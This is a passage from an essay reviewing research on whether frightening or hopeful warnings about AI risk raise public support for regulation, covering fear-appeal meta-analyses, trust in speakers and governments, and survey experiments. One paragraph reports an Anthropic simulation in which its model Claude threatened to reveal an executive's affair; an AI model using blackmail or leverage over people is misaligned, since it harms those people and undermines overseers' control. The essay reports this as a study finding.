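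To avoid comparing separate studies, Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at 19 comparisons in which the same researchers tested frightening messages with and without efficacy information, or with positive and negative versions of it. Messages with the information, or with the positive version of it, did better by 0.79, a large effect close to the 0.71 Peters and colleagues found. If this carried over to AI, explaining why a rule would work would raise support far more than making the danger sound worse.

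A more recent trial found no significant benefit from adding practical advice to a warning about health risks. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, tested an online Red Cross course about diseases linked to smoking, drinking, poor diet and inactivity. They randomly assigned 230 adults, mostly in Mexico, to one of three versions. One described only the dangers. The other two added practical advice and an explanation of how healthier habits help, either before or after the dangers. The three groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they intended to change their habits or how defensively they reacted.

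The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Moussaoui and colleagues designed it to detect a medium-sized effect and observed a smaller one. The main comparison was between 79 people who saw only the dangers and 67 who then received advice. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about *d* = 0.47. Tannenbaum and colleagues' figures suggest that an efficacy message adds about 0.22, and detecting that would take more than 300 people in each group. The trial would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as 0.79, so it provides some evidence that efficacy information does not always help that much.

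This is weak evidence against Witte's model, though, because the added advice did not noticeably raise perceived efficacy, which already averaged about 17.6 out of 20 and had little room to rise. People with higher scores intended more strongly to change and were less likely to avoid thinking about the subject, but healthier or more confident people might differ in these ways without any course.

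Research that Moussaoui and colleagues review also casts doubt on the model's sharp division between danger control and fear control. In one experiment, greater fear made people both more persuaded and more defensive. In a study of smokers in four countries, those who resented the warnings on cigarette packs were slightly more likely to try to quit. People who complain about alarmist articles on AI may therefore still support the rule the articles recommend.

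### When the response is a law

People who want a dangerous AI system kept off the market have to rely on legislators, inspectors, companies and foreign governments. Response efficacy therefore involves several beliefs, and a person may hold some without the others.

Most basically, people need to believe that the rule would reduce the danger if everyone obeyed it. A testing requirement helps only if the tests can find the dangerous ability, and a licence helps only if the regulator can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. A release ban does not prevent harm that a system causes inside the company that built it.

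People also have to believe that the government would enforce the rule. They have some reason to believe this, since Anthropic switched off two models after receiving the export control directive of June 2026. But those models and their owner were publicly known. Finding a company that has hidden a dangerous test result is much harder, and people who think regulators are incompetent or too close to industry will doubt that they could do it.

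Vance's doubt about whether other countries would follow the United States is a bigger obstacle for people who warn of extinction than for people who warn of local harms. An American rule that keeps chatbots from giving children harmful advice can protect American children even if no other country adopts it, but a ban meant to prevent human extinction could fail if a single foreign developer ignored it.

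When a rule needs several things to go right, the doubts about each one multiply. A person might think that a ban has an 80% chance of working if everyone obeys it, that the government has a 70% chance of enforcing it, and that other countries have a 40% chance of following if it does. These invented numbers imply only about a 22% chance of success (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4). Persuading this person that enforcement is 90% likely would raise the figure to 29%, while persuading them that other countries are 80% likely to follow would raise it to 45%. A more vivid description of the danger doesn't address any of these doubts, so a campaigner would do best to find out which is the largest and address that one.

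The belief that one citizen's support matters is the closest equivalent to self-efficacy, and it weakened after *The Day After*. Low self-efficacy should do little to reduce stated support, because answering a poll question is easy, but it is more likely to discourage people from attending a meeting or giving money. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can succeed by acting together, and a person can have it while thinking their own contribution is negligible.

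In the nearest evidence from older experiments, a review by Bigsby and Albarracín, environmental messages had one of the smallest effects of any topic, at 0.06, while messages about cancer had an effect of 0.55. One person's recycling does very little for the climate, so the gap could arise because people doubt that their actions would help. But the environmental figure comes from only 11 comparisons, and the review counted intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. A review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, which included attitudes, found a larger effect for environmental messages. People may also reasonably approve of a law that they think will probably fail, if it burdens them little and the danger is great.

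Unlike most smokers, people who fear AI but doubt that a proposed ban would work can support a different policy, such as faster American development to stay ahead of China. In Witte's terms this is danger control, since they accept the warning and act on it, but in a survey about the ban their answers would look the same as denial. To tell the two apart, researchers must also ask how serious people think the danger is and what else they would support.

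This suggests a different reading of Soares's complaint about SB 1047. The bill may have seemed out of proportion to the warning because nobody expects annual reports to prevent extinction. A worldwide halt would be a more convincing answer to that danger if every country obeyed it, but it is much harder to enforce and depends completely on other governments. Asking for a stronger rule can therefore raise one part of response efficacy while lowering the others, so support could rise or fall.

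## The case that trust decides how a warning is received

Few people can check for themselves whether an AI system is dangerous or whether a testing rule would catch the danger, so most have to take someone else's word for it. A third view of warnings therefore holds that the same message can persuade one listener but not another because they trust different people. If that is right, campaigners who argue about how frightening to be should think more about who delivers the warning.

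### Speakers, companies and governments

Trust in this debate can mean trust in the person giving the warning, in the companies that build AI, or in the government that would enforce a rule. Someone can have a lot of one kind and little of another, and each kind should affect support for rules differently.

Trust in the speaker affects whether people believe in the danger. Listeners who think the speaker is honest and well informed should see a greater threat, while those who think the speaker is a crank or a salesman will dismiss the message. That dismissal can look like fear control even if the listener was never afraid. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked adults whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. The trusted sources included researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists,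 but one in five people trusted nobody.

If people trust AI companies to hold back a dangerous system, a law seems to add little except delay, so distrust of companies should raise demand for rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites a study from another industry that fits this, in which people who trusted the fuel industry were less willing to support regulation of petrol supplies.

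Trust in government mainly affects response efficacy, because whether people think a rule will work depends partly on whether they expect officials to enforce it. A woman in one of the focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Distrust of government should therefore lower support for rules. But trust could also make people less worried, since they may assume that officials are watching the industry.

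People who distrust both companies and government want a rule but expect it to fail. Some may prefer a different enforcer. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026). Of those surveyed, 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who picked an institution, more than half chose a public-private or multinational partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as no opinion, though it could equally mean distrust of everyone on the list.

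They also found that each extra point of importance people gave to oversight was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership as the overseer rather than "none of the above". The odds of choosing the US government were 12% higher, and the odds of choosing private firms were 9% lower.

### The interested speaker

The leaders of AI companies know more about their systems than most outsiders do, and they also have more to gain or lose from what the public believes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development and proposing a three-part plan to regulate the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

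A warning from the head of an AI lab may be credible because it goes against the speaker's interest. A carmaker that tells drivers its brakes may fail is probably telling the truth, since it will lose sales by saying so. Soares relies on similar reasoning when he points out that the heads of AI labs themselves say there is a real issue. Agreement between competitors may add to the effect. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it rare for the major labs to agree on something so critical.

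Suspicious listeners may think the warning serves the speaker's interest after all. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slower AI race, Anthropic was winning it, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Strict rules can also hurt smaller rivals more than large companies, which can spread compliance costs over more customers.

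At its worst, this is what political scientists call regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for cases in which industry influence leads to policies that harm the public interest, and reports on interviews with 17 experts about how this might happen in AI. Agreement between the leading labs doesn't rule out capture, because all of them would benefit from a rule that kept newcomers out.

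How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how likely the speaker would have been to give it if there were no danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is dangerous. The listener also thinks its maker would have a 60% chance of warning the public about a dangerous system but only a 10% chance of warning about a safe one, because warnings cost sales. A warning should then raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 60%:

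(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

Now suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance the maker would warn about a safe system, because talk of danger attracts investors. The same warning then raises the estimate from 20% to only 23%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how ordinary suspicion can make a warning nearly useless without making it backfire. The estimate would fall below 20% only if the listener thought the maker was more likely to warn about a safe system than a dangerous one, which is possible because a company with something to hide might keep quiet.

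People who distrust the speaker may also still support rules. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation too, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Both writers accept much of the warning but distrust the people offering the solution.

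Many Americans seem to think the same way. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,690 US adults in which 43% said the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies. Only 9% said the rules were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% said both motives counted equally, and 33% were unsure. Yet 89% supported mandatory independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Even if everyone who didn't support review was in the 43% who thought the rules mainly benefited the companies, about three-quarters of that group must have supported it.

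A company leader's warning might therefore raise support for regulation in general while lowering support for the particular rules the leader proposes. Opponents can also easily respond by attacking the speaker. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reported that President Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown and lashed out at Anthropic. In Engagious's focus groups, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

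### Trust and perceived risk in an American survey

Bullock and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on trust and support for restrictions. They analysed an online survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023, with quotas to match the population on age, sex, race, education, income and region. They measured support for slowing AI development separately from support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, on the data centres that could train it and on sentient AI. They measured perceived risk by asking whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations.

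They then estimated how strongly trust predicted support, with and without taking perceived risk into account:

| Predictor | Slowing development, trust only | Slowing development, trust and risk | Bans, trust only | Bans, trust and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
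| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

Each number is the difference in support, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on the predictor but are alike on everything else in the analysis, including age, income and political orientation. Support for slowing development, measured on a seven-point scale, was about 0.76 points higher for each standard deviation of perceived risk and 0.25 points higher for each standard deviation of trust in government.

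As predicted, people who trusted government more wanted more restriction, and people who trusted companies more wanted less, except on bans after controlling for perceived risk. But perceived risk predicted support for slowing development three times as strongly as trust in government did, and support for bans nearly five times as strongly.

The result for government is weaker evidence about trust than it appears, because only one of the three questions behind it was about how much people trusted governments. The other two were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is closer to response efficacy. When Bullock and colleagues used the trust question alone, its coefficient fell to 0.08 for both kinds of policy. This suggests that support depends more on whether people think the government can control AI than on whether they trust the government in general.

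The association is also positive only after adjustment for other attitudes. Before adjustment, people who said they trusted governments were less likely to support slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) or banning it (−0.20), probably because they also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems and saw less risk. Among people who trust companies equally, those who trust government more tend to want more regulation. But a campaigner who sought out people with high trust in government would mostly find people relaxed about AI.

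Comparing the coefficients for risk and trust may also understate the importance of trust. Adding perceived risk to the analysis roughly halved the coefficient relating trust in companies to support for slowing development, from −0.27 to −0.14. People who trust companies may see less danger and therefore want fewer rules. In that case, some of the predictive power attributed to perceived risk would come from trust. It is also possible that people distrust AI companies because they already think AI is dangerous.

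Trust and perceived risk overlap so much that the importance of trust depends on which is counted first. Age, income and the other background factors explained 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI. Adding trust raised this to 28%, and then adding perceived risk raised it to 46%, so the two look about equally important in that order. Perceived risk on its own, however, would explain about 36% (the square of its correlation of 0.60), leaving at most 10 points for trust and everything else. The survey cannot show how much of the shared portion is due to trust and how much to perceived risk.

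### Evidence from other countries

Trust was an even weaker predictor in a larger survey that extended beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India. Respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation on a seven-point scale. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity, with other differences held constant. People with high trust in government scored only 0.12 points higher than people with low trust, and the difference for trust in technology firms was 0.13 points. Neither trust difference was statistically significant.

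The figure for technology firms has the opposite sign from the prediction, since people who trust companies should see less need for rules. This may be because the question didn't say who would do the regulating, and someone who trusts technology firms could want the firms to do it. The figures also average over seven countries, and trust in the Chinese government may have little in common with trust in the American one.

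The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, come from governments or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally. The main results are marginal means, which show how often people chose proposals with a given feature, averaged over the other features. People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. Because the features varied at random, the 12-point gap is a causal effect of the proposals' content. Everyone read the same kind of balanced introduction to AI's benefits and risks, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a warning.

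Trust did correlate with views about who should write the rules. People who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for government rules over rules written by technology companies. People who trusted technology companies more had a weaker preference, though even they slightly favoured government. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan these comparisons in advance and describe them as exploratory.

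*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany to build a Bayesian network, a map of which answers help predict which others, directly or through other answers. The network estimates that 90% of people support legal requirements for AI. The best predictor of support was whether people thought the European Union's planned AI rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough. Its importance was 32.9%, compared with 13.4% for voting intention, 12.3% for having recently seen AI in the media, and only 0.4% for fear that AI will become uncontrollable.

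Fear that AI might become uncontrollable was nevertheless by far the best predictor of views on the EU rules, with an importance of 87.7%. Among people who strongly agreed that it might, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. With support for legal requirements already near its ceiling, fear seems to matter more for how strict Germans want the law to be than for whether they want one.

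These importance figures are more reliable as a ranking than as exact shares. Cremaschi and colleagues describe them as shares of the variation in people's answers, which would mean that views on the EU rules explain 32.9% of the variation in support for legal requirements. The probabilities they publish imply only about 4.5%. The survey also had no direct question about trust. The closest question was whether the EU's rules are adequate, and only about 23% of people had heard of those rules.

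### From correlations to messages

None of these surveys shows how trust changes the effect of a warning. The theory predicts that a frightening message raises support among people who trust the speaker and does little among people who don't. Bullock and colleagues estimated how trust and perceived risk each relate to support, but they didn't show anyone a message. Their strong result for perceived risk therefore doesn't show that raising perceived risk would raise support, and they say that their data cannot test causation.

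The surveys count against the strongest version of the theory, in which trust alone decides how people respond to a warning. Among people with similar levels of trust, those who saw more danger wanted considerably more restriction. But they could have seen more danger because they trusted someone who warned them, and none of the three surveys measured whether people trusted the source of a particular warning.

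Testing this requires an experiment that varies the speaker while keeping the message the same. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran one with 2,142 Americans. Some read about AI's heavy energy use, some about how AI could save energy, and a control group read neither. The information came from either a scientist or a journalist. Reading about heavy energy use raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100, from an average of about 42 in the control group. The source made little difference to this or almost any other outcome.

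Brodeur and colleagues also cite an experiment on home heating in which the content of a message mattered but the knowledge and trustworthiness of the messenger did not. But judging from their published results, their own comparison of messengers had a margin of error of about 6 points on support for regulation, so the messenger could have mattered as much as the message without the experiment detecting it. The messengers they compared, scientists and journalists, are both outsiders with no AI product to sell. Suspicion should matter most when the speaker is the head of an AI company, which they did not test.

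## What experiments with frightening articles about AI found

Brodeur and colleagues varied who gave a warning and what it said about AI's electricity use, but they didn't try to make one version more frightening than another. Most other experiments on messages about AI also give people different facts and measure the change in opinion, so they can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of learning something. Johanna Roniger's experiment, for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, came closer to separating the two by describing the same danger in three emotional tones.

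### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

In 2023 Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans, about 300 per group, to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or because people lost control of them. The fear article described only the risks, while the hope article also highlighted promising efforts to reduce them. The mixed article began with fear and moved towards hope. Readers then reported which emotions they had felt.

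All participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised these ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among readers of the fear article, 9% (roughly 27 people) chose 7, compared with 2% (roughly 6 people) in the control group. The share choosing 1 was a third as large among readers of the fear article as in the control group. The fear that readers felt explained most of the increase, but they also found the fear article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

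Roniger then asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for it. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences among the three articles were not statistically significant. The fear article raised support without offering a remedy, which counts against the idea that a warning backfires unless it explains what to do. However, the survey question that followed proposed a familiar remedy.

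The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Readers who felt afraid were more likely to support the pause, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to. Women and older people also supported it more. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* describes the same proposal as a pause on training models more capable than GPT-4, so these results are about developing AI, not releasing it.

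Hope may have increased support for a regulator more than for a pause because an article about promising safety work could easily encourage two different hopes. One is that a regulator would succeed, which is a reason to want one. The other is that researchers already have the danger under control, which is a reason to let them continue.

This was Roniger's first experiment of this kind, she had one summer for it, and she says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Running that many tests makes it more likely that some results were significant by chance. She also wrote the articles herself and used only one for each emotion. The hope and fear articles differed in their facts as well as their tone, so the hope article may have done well because of an argument or phrase that had little to do with hope.

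The lack of a detected difference in support for regulation is also weaker evidence than it seems. With 300 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about *d* = 0.23 between two articles. Adding an efficacy message had an effect of about that size in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, so Roniger could easily have missed such a benefit.

Americans have heard much more about AI since 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of extinction risks, regularly asks them to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto reports that the share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Otto calls the measure rough because some people give careless or inconsistent answers. Pew's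 figure for general concern about AI hardly moved over most of that period, so people may now connect AI with extinction more readily without being more worried overall.

Support for control over AI is also very high now. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. If Roniger repeated her experiment today, support for the regulator might already be too high for an article to raise it much, though support for the pause probably would not be.

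### How two routes to support can cancel out

Roniger argues that the articles tied because they raised support in different ways. The fear article raised support by frightening readers, since frightened readers were more supportive of a regulator. Readers of the hope article thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible, which raised their support. Fear, perceived efficacy and credibility are mediators, meaning that a message changes them and they then change the outcome.

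The effect through one mediator is the change in the mediator multiplied by the mediator's effect on the outcome. The example below uses invented numbers and leaves out credibility for brevity. All answers are on seven-point scales. Each extra point of fear raises support for a regulator by 0.2 points, and each extra point of belief that regulation works raises it by 0.4 points.

| Article | Added fear | Added belief that regulation works | Support gained through fear | Support gained through belief | Total gain |
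|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 2.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Hope | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Mixed | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Full fear and full belief | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Compared with the hope article, the fear article gains 0.3 points of support because it causes more fear and loses 0.3 because it does less to strengthen belief in the remedy. Both fear and belief affect support, but the two differences cancel, so the articles' total effects are the same.

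The mixed article does no better in this example because its hopeful half calms readers. Roniger's own mixed article raised perceived risk less than the fear article did, possibly for the same reason. The article in the last row would do best, but it would have to explain the remedy without making the danger feel smaller, which may be hard.

The multipliers in such an analysis are much less certain than the totals, because Roniger could randomize which article people read but not how much fear they felt. People who already dislike AI probably feel more fear when they read any of the articles, and they would probably support a regulator anyway. Fear would then predict support even if it had no effect on it. Belief that a regulator would work has the same problem, since people who already want one tend to say that it would work.

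The calculation also assumes that each one-point increase in fear adds the same amount of support, regardless of what the reader thinks of the remedy. Under Witte's extended parallel process model, the effect of fear depends on that opinion.

### Articles about harms and benefits

Two larger experiments also measured support for regulation, but they varied the facts that people read. For one of them, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen surveyed about 3,000 Americans in May 2024. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read one of similar length on how AI would harm the same things, for example by leaving students unable to write. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

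Brodeur and colleagues used narrower texts in 2025. The negative one said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. The positive one said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies.

| Experiment | Question | Scale | Effect of reading about harms | Effect of reading about benefits |
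|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues | Will AI be good for jobs, health care and other areas? | 1 to 7 | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Palm and colleagues | Is federal regulation important? | 1 to 7 | +0.21 | No significant reduction |
| Palm and colleagues | Should scientists understand possible problems before releasing more AI? | 1 to 7 | +0.31 | Not significant |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Will AI be good for the environment? | −100 to 100 | −29.4 | +20.5 |
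| Brodeur and colleagues | Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | −100 to 100 | +5.4 | −4.2 (not significant) |

In both experiments, reading about harms changed people's beliefs about AI much more than their views on regulation. Beliefs moved by 13% to 15% of the scale's width, and support for regulation by only 3% to 4%. Judging from the published significance tests, the effect on regulation was about *d* = 0.1 in each experiment, which would raise support from 50% to about 54%. This effect size is close to the 0.14 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals in the general population.

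The question about understanding problems before release is the closest of these to a deployment restriction, and answers to it shifted slightly more than answers to the question about federal regulation. The standard is very demanding, since nobody can foresee every problem with a new technology, but the question doesn't mention an agency or penalty. People may find it easier to agree with a principle of caution than with a larger role for the federal government.

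Good news about AI did little to reduce support for rules. This suggests that advocates of regulation can admit AI's benefits without losing much support. Many people apparently want rules for a technology they expect to help them, as Annenberg's poll also found.

Both results on regulation need some caution. Brodeur and colleagues registered their prediction in advance and used a one-sided test, which gave a *p*-value of 0.027. A two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the screening caused much of that gap, people in the article groups were more patient and attentive on average than those in the control group, and the comparison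 is no longer fully random.

Neither experiment measured how afraid people felt or whether they thought regulation would work. Three experiments at the University of Zurich, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, also varied which dangers people read about.

Changing the facts people read can also change their broader views, which further complicates the comparison. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, a text only about electricity lowered people's expectations of AI's overall effect on humanity by 10.5 points. In the *Science Communication* experiment, reading about AI's harms made people less confident that science solves more problems than it creates. This could affect support for a testing rule, which relies on scientists to find the dangers.

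### Studies without a control group

Some of the largest reported effects come from studies that questioned the same people before and after a warning, with no control group. *Paper Summary* (Georgiadis, 2023), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, describes a test of news articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten groups of 50. One of the videos was a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This increase is close to the one Kestin and Soares found at Harvard, and it is open to the same doubts.

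Georgiadis also found that, on average, 40% of people ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction after seeing a news item, or mentioned it for the first time. This measure counts only changes in the expected direction, so careless answers can raise the figure but not lower it. Because each group saw a different real news item, the study did not vary fear or the facts in a controlled way. It also did not measure whether support for restrictions rose.

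In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven media items. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. It also suggests that trusted outlets persuade more. After items from Fox News, which about 58% of viewers and readers trusted, around 30% of people gave AI a more prominent place among extinction risks. After the most effective items, which came from outlets that more than 80% trusted, about 50% did.

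Trust in the outlet can't be the whole explanation, because two articles in *Time* had very different effects. One by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the average extinction estimate by 11 points, the most of any item, while one by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. Yudkowsky's result is consistent with the argument for blunt warnings, but only 50 people saw each item. With groups that small, even the 20-point gap between Fox News and the best items is barely larger than its margin of error.

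In a pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 80% of participants said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation after reading about catastrophic risks for about three minutes. This figure is even less reliable than a before-and-after comparison, because participants judged for themselves how much their views had changed, and many people will say an article influenced them just to be polite.

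*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* offers a better comparison of emotional force. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI that either followed an identifiable victim or described the victims as statistics. Every story raised concern, but those about individuals raised it significantly more, and readers' ratings of how vivid the stories were explained the difference. However, a vivid story isn't necessarily a frightening one, and the result concerns worry about AI, not support for rules.

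### What a frightening article does to faith in testing

An experiment run between January and May 2026 suggests that frightening articles can weaken belief in the remedy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages, with excerpts from three real articles about AI's dangers. One was a report by Anthropic on a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

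Before and after reading, people rated how much can be achieved by testing an AI system, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "to a very large extent". Among readers of the Doomsday packet, the average fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Their average rating of AI's overall effect on society also fell, from 2.25 to 1.85.

The questions about testing changed from how far it could remove flaws, prevent hacking and protect people from harm to how far it could prevent harmful uses, false statements and unexpected outcomes. The later questions may have been harder to answer positively, which alone could explain a fall in confidence. But the 718 people who read neutral articles about AI answered the same questions, and their confidence rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points. Compared with them, the Doomsday readers lost about half a point.

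Agreement that humans might lose control of AI fell by 0.14 points among Doomsday readers and by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the neutral groups. Agreement probably fell in the neutral groups because the later questions contained stronger statements, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. The Doomsday packet therefore seems to have raised concern about loss of control compared with neutral reading.

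Hou and colleagues did not measure fear, so the facts in the packet, rather than fear, may explain their results. An article about a model that resorts to blackmail gives even a calm reader good reason to doubt that testing catches everything. They also recruited participants online, and only 97 read the Doomsday packet.

The loss of faith in testing could raise or lower support for restrictions, and Hou and colleagues didn't ask about policy. Someone who doubts that tests work has less reason to want a rule that allows release after a test, but may have more reason to want a pause or a ban, which depends less on tests. This could help explain why Roniger's fear article did relatively well on the pause, although she asked about the effectiveness of regulation and not about testing.

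### Does fear add support of its own?

Fear probably adds some support for restrictions beyond what comes from believing they would work. In Roniger's analysis, frightened readers were more supportive of a regulator, though she concluded that conveying the effectiveness of regulation mattered even more. Her fear article also raised support for both the regulator and the pause without arguing for either. For general regulation, the gain is likely to be small if the effects of about 0.1 in the two larger experiments are a fair guide. Those effects may be due as much to information as to fear.

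If frightening articles also reduce belief in regulation, their total effect on support is smaller than the effect of fear alone. Suppose the fear article in the invented example also lowered belief in regulation by 0.5 points. It would still raise support by 0.4 points through fear but lower it by 0.2 through belief, so a researcher would observe a gain of only 0.2. A campaigner could try to recover the lost 0.2 points by explaining how the rule would address the danger the article describes.

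To settle the question, researchers would need to vary fear and belief in the remedy separately, with several articles for each combination. They would also need about 12,500 people, roughly ten times as many as Roniger had, to have an 80% chance of detecting that belief in the remedy changes the effect of fear by *d* = 0.1. A trial from June 2026, registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, showed people one of three videos and measured support for AI regulation, but it will not settle the question because its primary outcomes include neither fear nor belief that regulation would work.

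## Whether extinction or everyday harm persuades more people

People who warn the public about AI have to choose which danger to emphasize as well as what tone to use. Soares wants campaigners to lead with extinction. Others who share his worry think most listeners will ignore that message and would rather talk about lost jobs and chatbots that harm children.

### The argument against leading with extinction

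Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have not mobilised the public and probably won't. They think the danger is real but object to the warnings as a tactic. Their argument starts from salience, which is how high people rank an issue among all the problems they care about. When salience is low, lobbyists and officials tend to settle policy without the public, which in the United States currently favours rapid development. Strong support for AI rules in polls changes little if few people care enough to act on it. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, though its importance had risen more in a year than that of any other issue.

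Trippenbach and colleagues describe three psychological obstacles to making AI risk more salient by talking about extinction. One is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and playing down the reminder. If so, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would attract attention without persuading people.

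Research on health warnings gives little support to the idea that reminders of death make a message backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable backfire from mentioning death. Messages about cancer did well in Bigsby and Albarracín's review, even though cancer is about as direct a reminder of death as a campaign can use.

Another obstacle is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After five years it could do tasks that take 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. Someone who imagines it gaining one hour every six months would expect only 11 hours. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why scenarios such as *AI 2027* seem unrealistic to many readers. But people don't need to calculate this growth to feel that AI is moving too fast, and 64% of Americans already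 feel that way. The same bias should also make people underestimate future job losses, which Trippenbach and colleagues recommend as a theme.

The last obstacle is that people struggle to relate an AI takeover to their own lives. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and while any parent can imagine losing a child, nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But people may not need a personal stake to worry about AI. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a survey for the website Clearer Thinking in which 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. In a March 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer jobs because of AI, while 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year. People may still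 be more willing to act on dangers to their own families.

Trippenbach and colleagues believe the 1983 film *The Day After* changed opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They attribute this to viewers having a personal reference, because many people then remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. But surveys from the time found little change in views on policy, so the film may not be an exception that needs explaining.

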